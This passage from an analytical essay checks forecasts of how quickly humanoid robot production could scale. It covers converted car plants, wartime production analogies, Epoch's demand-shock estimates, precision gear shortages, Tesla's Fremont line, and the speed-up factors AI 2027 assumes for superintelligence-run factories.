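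| Half the plants convert, at Denain and Rivière's output per square foot | 40 million |

The two corrections Todd accepted reduce the estimate to about 210 million robots a year, a fifth of the headline billion. Todd could fairly say that this would still transform the economy. But if each robot lasted three years, the stock would level off at about 630 million, well short of the billions of people who do physical jobs. At Todd's original 840 million a year, it would level off at about 2.5 billion.

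Todd passed on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production, and he thought lithium supply might become a problem above 100 million robots a year. The tenfold figure looks too high. Todd assumes that a robot draws 0.3 kilowatts, so it would need a 2.4 kilowatt-hour battery to run for eight hours between charges. A billion of these batteries would hold 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with current world battery output of about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Denain and Rivière.

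Building a billion robots a year would take slightly more than all the batteries the world now makes. Demand would reach ten times current output only if each robot had enough battery capacity to run for almost three days. Converting car plants would also free some supply, since a 60 kilowatt-hour electric car uses as much battery capacity as 25 robots. But a robot working around the clock would need more than 3,000 charges in three years and might need a second battery. Building a billion robots a year would probably put a serious strain on lithium supplies, but building 210 million would strain them much less.

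The maintenance objection came from a reader who had often flown to Monterrey, Mexico, on planes full of technicians going to service factory equipment. Todd first answered that a robot with a three-year life would not need much maintenance, and that robot repair shops would become as common as car repair shops. He guessed that car owners spend less than 10% of a car's price on maintenance each year. The reader replied that an average American car covers about 45,000 miles in three years, while one running 20 hours a day would cover about a million. At that rate, yearly maintenance could cost 220% of the purchase price.

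Todd accepted that hardware might cost twice his estimate, and in his post he budgeted a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance. Even at the reader's figure, a $10,000 robot would cost only about $3 an hour, which would not threaten demand.

Maintenance may matter more for factory capacity, an effect that neither Shulman nor Todd calculated. If factories made a billion robots a year and each lasted three years, there would be 3 billion in use. Annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price would then cost as much as a billion new robots. Some of that money would pay for labour, but if most of it went on parts, the converted factories would have to divide their output between new robots and replacement parts.

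### Why "under five years"?

Todd's weight calculation doesn't cover how long conversion would take. He says that car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during the Second World War, and then that the industry could reach a billion robots a year "perhaps in under five years", but neither his original post nor the later version contains a calculation linking the two. He bases the time estimate on the wartime analogy and the size of the financial incentive.

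Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years means multiplying output by ten every year, or doubling it about every 3.6 months. American aircraft output grew 16-fold from 1940 to 1944. Replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, Todd acknowledged that wartime industry "didn't quite achieve" tenfold annual growth for five years. That understates the gap, since tenfold annual growth would have multiplied aircraft output by 10,000 in those four years.

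The analogy is better read as a claim about conversion. A converted plant starts with its own buildings, workers and machines, so it does not have to grow from the few robots the world makes today. The pace depends on how long one plant takes to convert and how many can convert at once. The wartime cases ranged from 55 days for Cadillac's light tank to three years for full output at Willow Run, so even the slowest would fit within five years. But Todd's figure requires converting nearly every car plant in the world, whereas the United States converted only its own car industry, with the government deciding who received scarce machines and materials.

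Modern conversions can be quick when the product stays similar. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American assembly plant takes six to ten months, and cite Ford's plant in Louisville, which switched from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. They also find that conversion saves little time in China, where a company with no budget limit can build a new factory in six to nine months. The wartime analogy is therefore least useful in China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots.

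Todd gives a slower case in which companies can't use car plants. Tesla more than doubled its car output in many of its early years. At one doubling a year, it would take about 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. In the discussion, he said a standard industrial trajectory would take 20 to 30 years on the long end. He expects advanced AI to shorten any of these times severalfold.

The starting point has already moved. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, a pace of at least 44,000 a year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two competing counts for the same period, one of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. The years needed to reach a billion depend much more on the growth rate than on which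 count is right:

| Growth in yearly robot output | Years from 10,000 a year | Years from 44,000 a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% a year | 44 | 38 |
| Doubling every year | 17 | 14.5 |
| Tenfold every year | 5 | 4.4 |

The 30% rate is Todd's lower bound. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were close to four times those of a year earlier. If that growth continued, output would reach a billion in a little over seven years without converting any car factories. Denain and Rivière doubt that it is a reliable trend, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing and few of the robots do useful work.

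A reader of Todd's newsletter thought Todd had identified the wrong bottleneck. Factories usually stop for lack of parts, the reader wrote, and a big car plant depends on several layers of suppliers across a whole region. Robots would need a similar network for more precise parts, many of which skilled workers still assemble by hand, and each finished robot would need calibration across all its joints. The reader preferred to compare the robots with surgical robots or chip-making equipment, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

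Todd partly anticipated this objection in his post, where he said that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might turn out to be the limit. He also asked readers who knew about manufacturing how easy conversion would be. The objection weakens his five-year timeline more than his capacity estimate, because a car plant cannot make robots faster than its suppliers can make joints, but those suppliers can eventually expand, as they did for cars. Denain and Rivière expect output of the scarcest component, precision gears for the joints, to rise severalfold by 2030.

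### A converted car line at Fremont

Tesla has now tried such a conversion at its factory in Fremont, California, where it stopped making the Model S and Model X in the spring of 2026 and used their space for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Tesla told investors that construction began after it had decommissioned the two car lines. The last cars came off the line in early May, and workers replaced the old equipment in about four months, according to *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

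Tesla kept very little of the old production system. The new equipment included a line bought from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for joints, batteries and other components. An Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. On a 2026 earnings call transcribed by AllMind, Elon Musk said that a new car company can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain". Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. This conversion reused a building and the company's experience of running a factory, but most of the machines and parts had to be new.

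*Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported in October that production had started and that the first robots had met Tesla's standard for mass production. That was five to six months after the last car, which is fast even by wartime standards. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year. It used to list the capacity of the Model S and X lines as 100,000 cars a year, so it plans to make about ten robots in place of each car. This is close to Todd's ratio and far above the one implied by Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures.

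Actual output is much lower. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week, that their hands broke and that suppliers could not keep up. Tesla gave no production figure in its October results. According to 易, Musk and other executives said that the hands remained the hardest part of the hardware because they use custom gears and are difficult to make durable. Shulman had also singled out the hands three years earlier.

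Musk said in October that Tesla was at least a year away from making 20,000 robots a week, or about the million a year it designed the line to produce. Even if Tesla meets that schedule, it will have taken at least 17 months to get from the last car to planned output, close to the 21 months between America's last civilian car and the peak of its mobilisation. Reaching Todd's billion robots would take about a thousand such lines, which would all need joints and hands at the same time.

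## Epoch's comparison of production before and after demand shocks

How soon suppliers could deliver that many joints depends on how fast production can grow once buyers want far more than factories can make. Denain and Rivière measure this growth in six earlier cases, four of them from the Second World War, and apply the result to robots. They imagine that robots become able to do most manual work within the next few years, so that demand is nearly unlimited and money is no longer scarce. They compare the result with a second estimate based on building times and the supply of parts.

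### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière start with the number of robots that factories made in 2025 and the growth in yearly output since 2022. The last column shows their doubling times as annual production multipliers.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | Annual multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
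| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |

These are very different products. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms are an old product, used mainly in electronics and car factories. Their growth has already sped up once, when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s. Quadrupeds are four-legged robots used for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

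Denain and Rivière write that if the trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These figures fit the stock of robots much better than yearly output. With a 33-month doubling time, factories would make about 73 million drones in 2031, bringing the total ever made to about 325 million.

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, which starts from a tiny base. So far the humanoid trend has slowed only a little. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the same starting figure. The firm then counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026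 total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

Other counts differ widely. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids for 2025 (Fortune, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure for the first half of 2026 that is nearly twice Counterpoint's worldwide figure. These differences matter less for growth rates than for totals, as long as both years' figures come from the same source. Someone who compared Omdia's 2025 figure with the Chinese body's 2026 figure would mistake a difference in counting for growth.

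Few of these robots do the work that the forecast is about. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. The trend so far therefore measures how quickly factories can produce robots for entertainment and research, many of them small and cheap, and a robot that could replace a warehouse worker might be harder to make.

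Market analysts expect growth to slow. The research firm IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Reaching that number from 54,000 in 2026 would mean doubling roughly every 15 months. Such forecasts may be too cautious. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026. By the end of September, Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 shipments worldwide, the great majority from Chinese firms.

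### Growth before and after each shock

For each historical case, Denain and Rivière give the annual production multiplier before and after the demand shock. The ratios and doubling times below follow from their figures.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 37 months | 8 months |
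| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 30 months | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | no growth | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 80 months | 30 months |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months |

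Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Soviet tanks and American fighters are at the two ends of that range, and American tanks and artillery shells are in between. Synthetic rubber is far above the range, and drones are below it. They also collected less comparable cases, including satellites, weight-loss drugs and goods that ran short during the Covid pandemic, but left them out of the main comparison.

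The key step is to assume that a shock would raise the multiplier for robots by the same factor:

new multiplier = current multiplier × ratio.

Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so it currently multiplies by 2^(12/10), or 2.30, each year. A ratio of 1.4 raises this multiplier to 3.22, for a doubling time of 7.1 months, and a ratio of 2.2 raises it to 5.05, for a doubling time of 5.1 months. Denain and Rivière publish a slightly wider range of 5 to 8 months.

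For robotic arms, the current annual multiplier is 2^(12/98), or 1.09. Multiplying it by the same two ratios, 1.4 and 2.2, gives 1.52 and 2.39, which cuts the doubling time from 98 months to between 10 and 20. The published range for mature types of robot is narrower, at 10 to 16 months. One way to reproduce it is to apply the ratio of 1.4 to wheeled robots, which gives 16 months, and the ratio of 2.2 to arms, which gives 10. If the range was built this way, it leaves out the slowest result, 20 months for arms, and the fastest, about 8 months for drones and wheeled robots.

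### Moving a ratio from tanks to robots

The same ratio cuts the doubling time of arms by four-fifths or more but that of quadrupeds by only a third to a half, because multiplying by a ratio adds the same amount of growth to every product, however fast it was growing before. Even a product with flat output would start doubling every 11 to 25 months. The historical ratio therefore accounts for 80% to 90% of the projected growth rate for arms and 29% to 49% for quadrupeds (measured in logarithms, so that the parts add up). The existing trend accounts for the rest.

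Other ways of using the same cases give very different answers. If we compare doubling times instead of multipliers, the doubling time fell by a factor of 4.6 for American fighters, 2.3 for Soviet tanks and 1.6 for American tanks. If the doubling time for arms fell by the same factors, it would be 21 to 62 months. If we instead ignore the earlier trend and assume that output of every product would grow as fast as fighter and tank production did, the doubling time would be 6 to 13 months.

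Copying the wartime rate makes the most sense for products like robotic arms, whose output grows slowly because demand is limited. Once demand stops being the limit, the old growth rate is a poor guide to how quickly factories can expand. Copying the rate makes less sense for quadrupeds, whose output already doubles every 10 months, because the slow end of the wartime range would imply that a surge in demand reduces their growth. Denain and Rivière's method avoids this absurd result only by assuming that an industry already growing fast can speed up as much as one that isn't growing. Their six cases don't settle whether it can, since American fighters and Soviet tanks had similar growth before the war but very different ratios.

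Synthetic rubber is an outlier mainly because the comparison divides growth after the shock by growth before it. After the shock, rubber output grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, barely faster than American tank output at 4.47. But tank output had already been growing quickly, while rubber output had not been growing at all, so rubber's ratio is much higher. Rubber also started from close to nothing. Three years of growth at 4.65 multiplies output a hundredfold, which an already large industry could hardly manage. Applied to quadrupeds, the rubber ratio would give a doubling time of three and a half months.

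Leaving rubber out of the range is reasonable, then, but rubber is still somewhat relevant to humanoids, whose output is also tiny compared with what buyers might want. Denain and Rivière draw the cautious lesson that the United States needed four years to build the industry, even in wartime and with the government paying.

The drone figures seem to describe the wrong product. The table in Denain and Rivière's report labels them as world production of FPV drones, the small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video feed and that both armies in Ukraine use as weapons. But they also write that FPV production began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year. At a multiplier of 1.32, output that reached 2 million after three years would have started at about 870,000, which is a lot for workshops to make. The multiplier is close to the 1.29 that they give for drones of all kinds,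 of which factories made 16 million in 2025. Most likely the figures cover the whole drone market, which would dilute a surge in one military type. If so, 1.19 seriously understates how much the war sped up production of the drones that armies wanted.

The drone forecast multiplies the trend from 2022 to 2025 by 1.4 to 2.2. That trend already includes the war in Ukraine, so the forecast treats growth during one demand shock as the normal rate and then adds a second shock.

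The ratios also depend on the choice of years, as American tank production shows. Official output rose from about 330 tanks in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, multiplying by an average of 4.47 a year, which matches Denain and Rivière's figure. Extending the period to 1944 or starting it in 1941 lowers the average to 2.7. Compared with the earlier multiplier of 2.57, either change would leave a ratio of about 1.05, or almost no acceleration. Stopping in 1943 is reasonable because the later fall in output reflects weaker demand. Starting in 1940 is harder to defend because the first year's twelvefold rise came from a base of a few hundred tanks.

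The evidence therefore supports a wider range than 1.4 to 2.2. The cases do show that output of complicated machines can double in 6 to 13 months when a government wants them badly enough, and that such growth can last about three years.

### Ten to thirty million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière convert the ratio into numbers of robots using a scenario in which the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027. They assume that by then, humanoid output will have reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time will have lengthened from 6 months to 9. The 2026 data fit this well. Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 a year, and output would have to double about every 10 months from there to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

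Production that doubles every 9 months grows by a factor of 2.52 a year. A ratio of 1.4 raises that factor to 3.53, which would take production from 200,000 humanoids a year to 8.8 million in three years. A ratio of 2.2 raises it to 5.54, which would take production to 34 million. Denain and Rivière round this range to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Much of the projected growth comes from the trend. Without a shock, three more years of doubling every 9 months would multiply output by 16, to 3.2 million a year. The historical ratio then multiplies that by 1.4³ to 2.2³, or about 3 to 11. The assumed slowdown affects the result about as much, as repeating the calculation with other doubling times for the end of 2027 shows.

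| Doubling time at the end of 2027 | Yearly output in 2030, no shock | Ratio of 1.4 | Ratio of 2.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 13 million | 35 million | 136 million |
| 9 months | 3.2 million | 9 million | 34 million |
| 12 months | 1.6 million | 4 million | 17 million |

The choice between these rows depends on how long a young industry with few useful customers can keep up its present pace. The wartime cases don't help with that choice, and Denain and Rivière use their judgement to choose 9 months.

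If the wartime growth rates of fighters and tanks replaced the trend, humanoid production would rise from 200,000 a year to between 1.4 and 18 million a year after three years. The low end seems implausible because it is below the no-shock figure. But the range as a whole is closer to Denain and Rivière's estimate from factories and parts than the range of 10 to 30 million is.

### Factories and workers

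The second estimate is based on what it would take to make that many robots. Its figure of 6 to 9 months for a new factory in China is a best case. The usual time is 10 to 12 months, though Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, which makes refitting an old car plant more attractive there. Until the new plants open, output can't rise much above its existing trend.

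These times cover only the period before production starts. Reaching full output takes longer, as it did at Willow Run and as Tesla expects at Fremont. Denain and Rivière allow for some delay by treating most of 2028 as construction time, which leaves about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030.

That allowance explains much of the gap between their two estimates. If humanoid output followed its trend through 2028 and grew at the shock rates only in 2029 and 2030, it would reach 6 to 15 million a year instead of 9 to 34 million. This correction involves some double counting, though, because the wartime averages already include months when tank and aircraft makers were still building their plants.

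Space and labour look manageable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, at the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière infer from Agility's factory. They estimate that it would take 40,000 workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, based on battery and car factories.

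The labour figure may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that density the same plants would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that Agility's staffing implies a higher number, but expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Hiring even 800,000 people would not be an obstacle for China, which employs many millions in manufacturing, but it would be a serious one for a smaller country.

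### The shortage of gears

Parts are a tighter limit. Factories already make enough cameras, bearings, wiring and simple motion sensors that robots could use ten or a hundred times as many without straining supply. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

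Denain and Rivière divide world output of each kind of reducer by the number in a typical humanoid. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit weight-bearing joints such as those in the thighs, and a humanoid needs six. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid needs four. Each of these supplies would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The supply of strain wave gears, the compact type used in wrists and fingers, would allow a million. These limits assume that every reducer goes to humanoids and none to the industrial machines that use them now.

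The next limits on humanoid production are not much higher. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids, roller screws for 1.5 million, and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière think the true figures for these parts are probably higher, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

Hands with more actuators would worsen the shortage of reducers. Denain and Rivière count roughly 50 actuators in each hand of Tesla's current Optimus. If other makers followed, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Tripling the number would cut the present limit from 500,000 humanoids to about 170,000. They point out that much warehouse and light factory work does not need such hands, and that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

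Gears are also expensive. The trade publication Machinery Market reports that gear makers earned about $16 million from humanoids in 2024 and about $80 million in 2025, when it says just over 10,000 robots were made. That is nearly $8,000 of gears per robot, or $5,000 on Denain and Rivière's higher count of robots. Todd expects the price of a whole humanoid to fall to $10,000 and eventually to $2,000, so gears would have to become several times cheaper as well as more plentiful.

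Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips. They must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require the ultra-clean rooms that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Under a demand shock, they consider a rise of 10 to 30 times plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million.

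The second estimate depends largely on this last judgement, which is itself a claim about how fast an industry can grow under pressure. Raising reducer output 10 to 30 times in three years means multiplying it by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, a rate comparable to that of wartime fighter production. Denain and Rivière support the figure by comparing reducers with solar panels and electric-car batteries, where Chinese firms accepted low margins and invested heavily. Their estimate from parts therefore doesn't use the wartime ratio, but it still relies on how fast other industries have grown.

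Their conclusions for the end of 2030, in millions of robots a year, compare as follows.

| Type | From demand shocks | Factories and parts: achievable | Factories and parts: plausible | Factories and parts: very hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | 10–30 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 | above 15 |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 | 2–5 | 8–15 | above 20 |
| Drones | 150–600 | 100–200 | 300–500 | 1,000 |

The two methods' results are closest for drones, which use few scarce parts and, as Ukraine showed, can be made without waiting for large factories. The results are furthest apart for quadrupeds, even though Denain and Rivière think the quadruped trend is the more reliable one.

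The achievable range for humanoids, 1.5 to 3 million a year, is just below the 3.2 million that the trend would give without a demand shock. Both estimates can be right only if the gear shortage slows growth before 2030, which is another reason to doubt the extrapolation behind the figure of 10 to 30 million.

Humanoids and quadrupeds also draw on the same supply of gears. Denain and Rivière's limits imply that a quadruped needs four planetary reducers. Making 5 to 10 million humanoids and 8 to 15 million quadrupeds in the same year would therefore take 62 to 120 million reducers, or 21 to 40 times current output. Most of that range exceeds the 10 to 30 times they consider plausible, so the upper figures for the two types are better treated as alternatives than added together.

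World totals also hide a difference between countries. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) reports that China will require export licences for large legged and wheeled robots, robot software and complete robot joints from 29 December 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Epoch AI posted questions to accompany the report, a small group of forecasters expects Chinese firms to ship about 67% of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. If officials refuse many licences, a robot maker in Texas could face a much lower limit on production than one in Shenzhen, and wartime multipliers would not show that difference.

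### People in charge, and no robots building robots

All of these figures describe a build-up that people manage and carry out. Denain and Rivière do not try to model superintelligent AI directing the work, and they mostly leave out robots that help make more robots. They expect that feedback to become crucial once many capable robots are at work. Robots could then build factories faster, make more of the scarce parts and generate data for training better robots, which would shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production.

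By Denain and Rivière's own numbers, the delay might be short in assembly. At 200,000 humanoids a year, one year's output would exceed the 40,000 to 120,000 people they think could run plants making 10 million. If the robots could do the job, the industry could staff its own factories almost from the start of the shock. But Denain and Rivière do not expect a shortage of assembly workers to limit production in those first three years. They expect construction and gears to limit it, and robots would have to speed up both before the forecast for 2030 changed much.

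The 10 to 30 million figure rests on doubling times of 5 to 7 months for humanoids. These describe the growth of one small product that draws labour, steel and machine tools from an economy thousands of times its size, so they don't show how fast a self-reproducing industry would grow.

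## Adjusting historical speeds for production run by AI

Denain and Rivière's doubling times assume that people manage the factories. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every kind of mental work, might increase output faster. One way to allow for this is to multiply a historical growth rate by a speed-up factor, s. If people would need T years to reach a given level of output, AI would need T/s years.

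This adjustment compresses time, so a factor of s raises the annual production multiplier to the power s. Output that grew tenfold a year under human managers would grow 100-fold a year with a factor of 2 and 100,000-fold with a factor of 5. Denain and Rivière's historical ratio instead multiplies the annual multiplier, so a ratio of 5 would turn tenfold growth into only fiftyfold growth.

### Kokotajlo's reply to Todd

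Daniel Kokotajlo made such an estimate in reply to Todd's calculation that converted car plants could make a billion robots a year. He first imagined the Second World War happening again in a world without superintelligence, but with everyone believing that humanoid robots are the key to victory. After a quick search, he judged that production of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He therefore guessed that humanoid output might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years, and could rise from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

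The five-year figure doesn't follow from the pattern he describes. Two years of tenfold growth would bring output to a million a year, and doubling every year after that would take another ten years to reach a billion. The early growth was also slower than tenfold a year, at least for aircraft of all types. Their output rose about tenfold from 1939 to 1941 and eightfold from 1940 to 1942.

Todd noticed part of the problem, replying that tenfold growth for five years "sounds like a lot", but otherwise roughly agreed about the human case. He expected early profit margins of 90% to 99% to push companies to expand, though he thought incentives and coordination had probably been stronger during the war.

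Kokotajlo then imagined superintelligence in charge of everything, with governments waiving red tape. It would have two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Ford and SpaceX. Within a week it might produce a slightly better robot design and a plan for refitting existing factories. Carrying out the plan might take six months and bring output to about a million robots a year. He guessed that annual output would reach a billion robots within about a year of superintelligence, and that most of them would be much more sophisticated than today's.

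One year instead of five is a speed-up factor of 5, and Todd agreed that a further speed-up of about that size was plausible. His own range was 2 to 10. How much the factor matters depends on the human growth path it shortens:

| Speed-up factor | Tenfold growth every year | Tenfold growth a year for two years, then yearly doubling | Tenfold growth over two years, then yearly doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
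| 1 | 5 years | 12 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

Each figure is the time to go from making 10,000 robots a year to making a billion. The path in the last column is closest to the early growth of American aircraft output. On that path, reaching a billion robots a year within one year would require a speed-up factor of about 15. Applying Todd's range of factors to all three paths gives times from six months to eight years.

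The table also assumes that AI shortens every delay equally. Suppose one of the five years in the first column consists of steps that better management can't hurry, such as letting concrete set or testing a gear until it wears out. Speeding up the other four years by a factor of 5 would then give a total of 1.8 years, and a factor of 10 would give 1.4, but no factor would bring the total below one year.

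### How AI 2027 uses the war and China

The published scenario has far fewer robots than Kokotajlo's reply to Todd. In the ending where the AI race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That is 12 million a year, about one-eightieth of the billion he suggested for the same stage. It is within the range that Denain and Rivière project for humanoids at the end of 2030 with human managers, although the scenario's robots include vehicles and fixed factory machines.

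In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, the first robots would come from converted car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted 10% of the factories "might be able to make 100,000 robots per month". This is one robot per car, compared with Todd's nine. The scenario then projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, only a few months after the company starts buying plants in February. At one robot per car, that would take every car factory in the country. The company would have to convert many more plants than the scenario mentions, build new ones, or make many robots that are much simpler than cars. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined converting all the car factories, and again compared this to wartime production.

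In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that conversion in their story goes "about 5x faster" than it did in the war. They call this a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences working around bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain. They give no production figure for the war, so the exact baseline for the speedup is unclear.

China's growth has a smaller role. It appears in a list of reference points for how fast the robot economy might grow once it exists:

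- The world economy doubles about every 20 years.
- Countries that develop especially fast, such as China, have sometimes doubled their economies in less than ten.
- A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.
- Some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks.

The scenario's robot economy would double in about a year if it were self-sufficient, and sooner while it could still buy from the human economy. The one-year figure is closest to the figure for the car factory. It does not come from adjusting China's growth the way wartime conversion is adjusted, because a fivefold speed-up of that growth would give a doubling time of up to two years.

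Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long a car factory takes to make its own weight in cars, using Tesla's plant in Shanghai as the example. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year, which weigh 1.5 million tons in total at about two tons each. To estimate the weight of the plant, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor space, they use the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet. If the plant weighed as much per square foot, it would weigh about 590,000 tons and make its own weight in cars in under five months. They expect the plant to be lighter than this because it doesn't have to support a skyscraper.

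The weakness of this calculation is that a car plant mostly assembles parts made by other plants. An economy copying itself would also have to copy the steelworks, parts factories, mines and power stations. If these weighed three times as much as the car plant, the doubling time would rise from under five months to about 19 months. Forethought also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but from factory accounts instead of weight.

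As the technology improves, the scenario's growth rate rises further, by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 32-fold) within a few years. That would cut the economy's doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months.

### The 2026 follow-up

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes what the group thinks governments should do instead of predicting what they will do. The plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China also agree to severe limits on robot production.

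Even with those limits, world GDP in the project's economic model grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 1.7-fold a year, and doubles about every 16 months. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, describe the economy as doubling roughly every year, which would compound to about 1,000-fold in a decade. At either rate, the group now projects that a deliberately restrained world would grow almost as fast as the self-sufficient robot economy of AI 2027.

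This suggests that its authors have not become more cautious about growth in general. It gives no reason to revise the fivefold speed-up of factory conversion, because GDP growth over a decade depends on much more than how quickly a car plant can change products.

### Where the factor of five comes from

The evidence for the factor is mostly about Elon Musk. Kokotajlo argued that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that superintelligence should be at least as far above Musk as Musk is above his typical competitors. The AI 2027 notes also cite Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10% of the usual time. Kokotajlo and Lifland are very sceptical of Huang's figure, and say they would otherwise project much faster growth.

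Kokotajlo used the rocket companies to answer people who expect physical bottlenecks to hold AI back. If one company can go five times faster than another in the same industry, the slower one wasn't working at a physical limit. But the comparison doesn't show how much faster than the leading company it is possible to go, which is what the speed-up factor is supposed to measure. A single company can also pay to get machine tools ahead of other buyers, but factories can't all do this at once.

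Tesla's conversion at Fremont is a better test, since it involves Musk, a car plant and humanoid robots. By Tesla's own schedule, it will take at least 17 months to go from building the last car to making robots at a rate of about a million a year. Kokotajlo allowed superintelligence six months to reach a million, so it would have to be nearly three times as fast as Tesla. That seems possible, particularly if AI could also solve the problems Tesla is having with the robots' hands.

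The record of the wartime plants is less encouraging. Ford took 36 months from groundbreaking to full output at Willow Run. A factor of 5 would cut this to about seven months, which is roughly the time Denain and Rivière give for just building a factory in China under the best conditions. Better management could have avoided many of Ford's problems. But the first bomber took 17 months, so even removing the entire delay between it and full output would have made Ford only about twice as fast.

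Converting an existing plant avoids most of the construction, so the factor could be larger for conversions. Cadillac took about 55 days to switch from cars to light tanks, and a factor of 5 would cut that to 11 days. Commenters on Todd's article disagreed about how far such cases apply to robots. One suspected that a car factory differs more from a modern robot factory than it did from a wartime aircraft factory. Another answered that cars and humanoids use similar batteries, motors, electronics and sensors, and that a basic factory robot could be slow, stay plugged in and wear out after a year. Tesla's need to replace most of the machines at Fremont supports the first commenter's suspicion.

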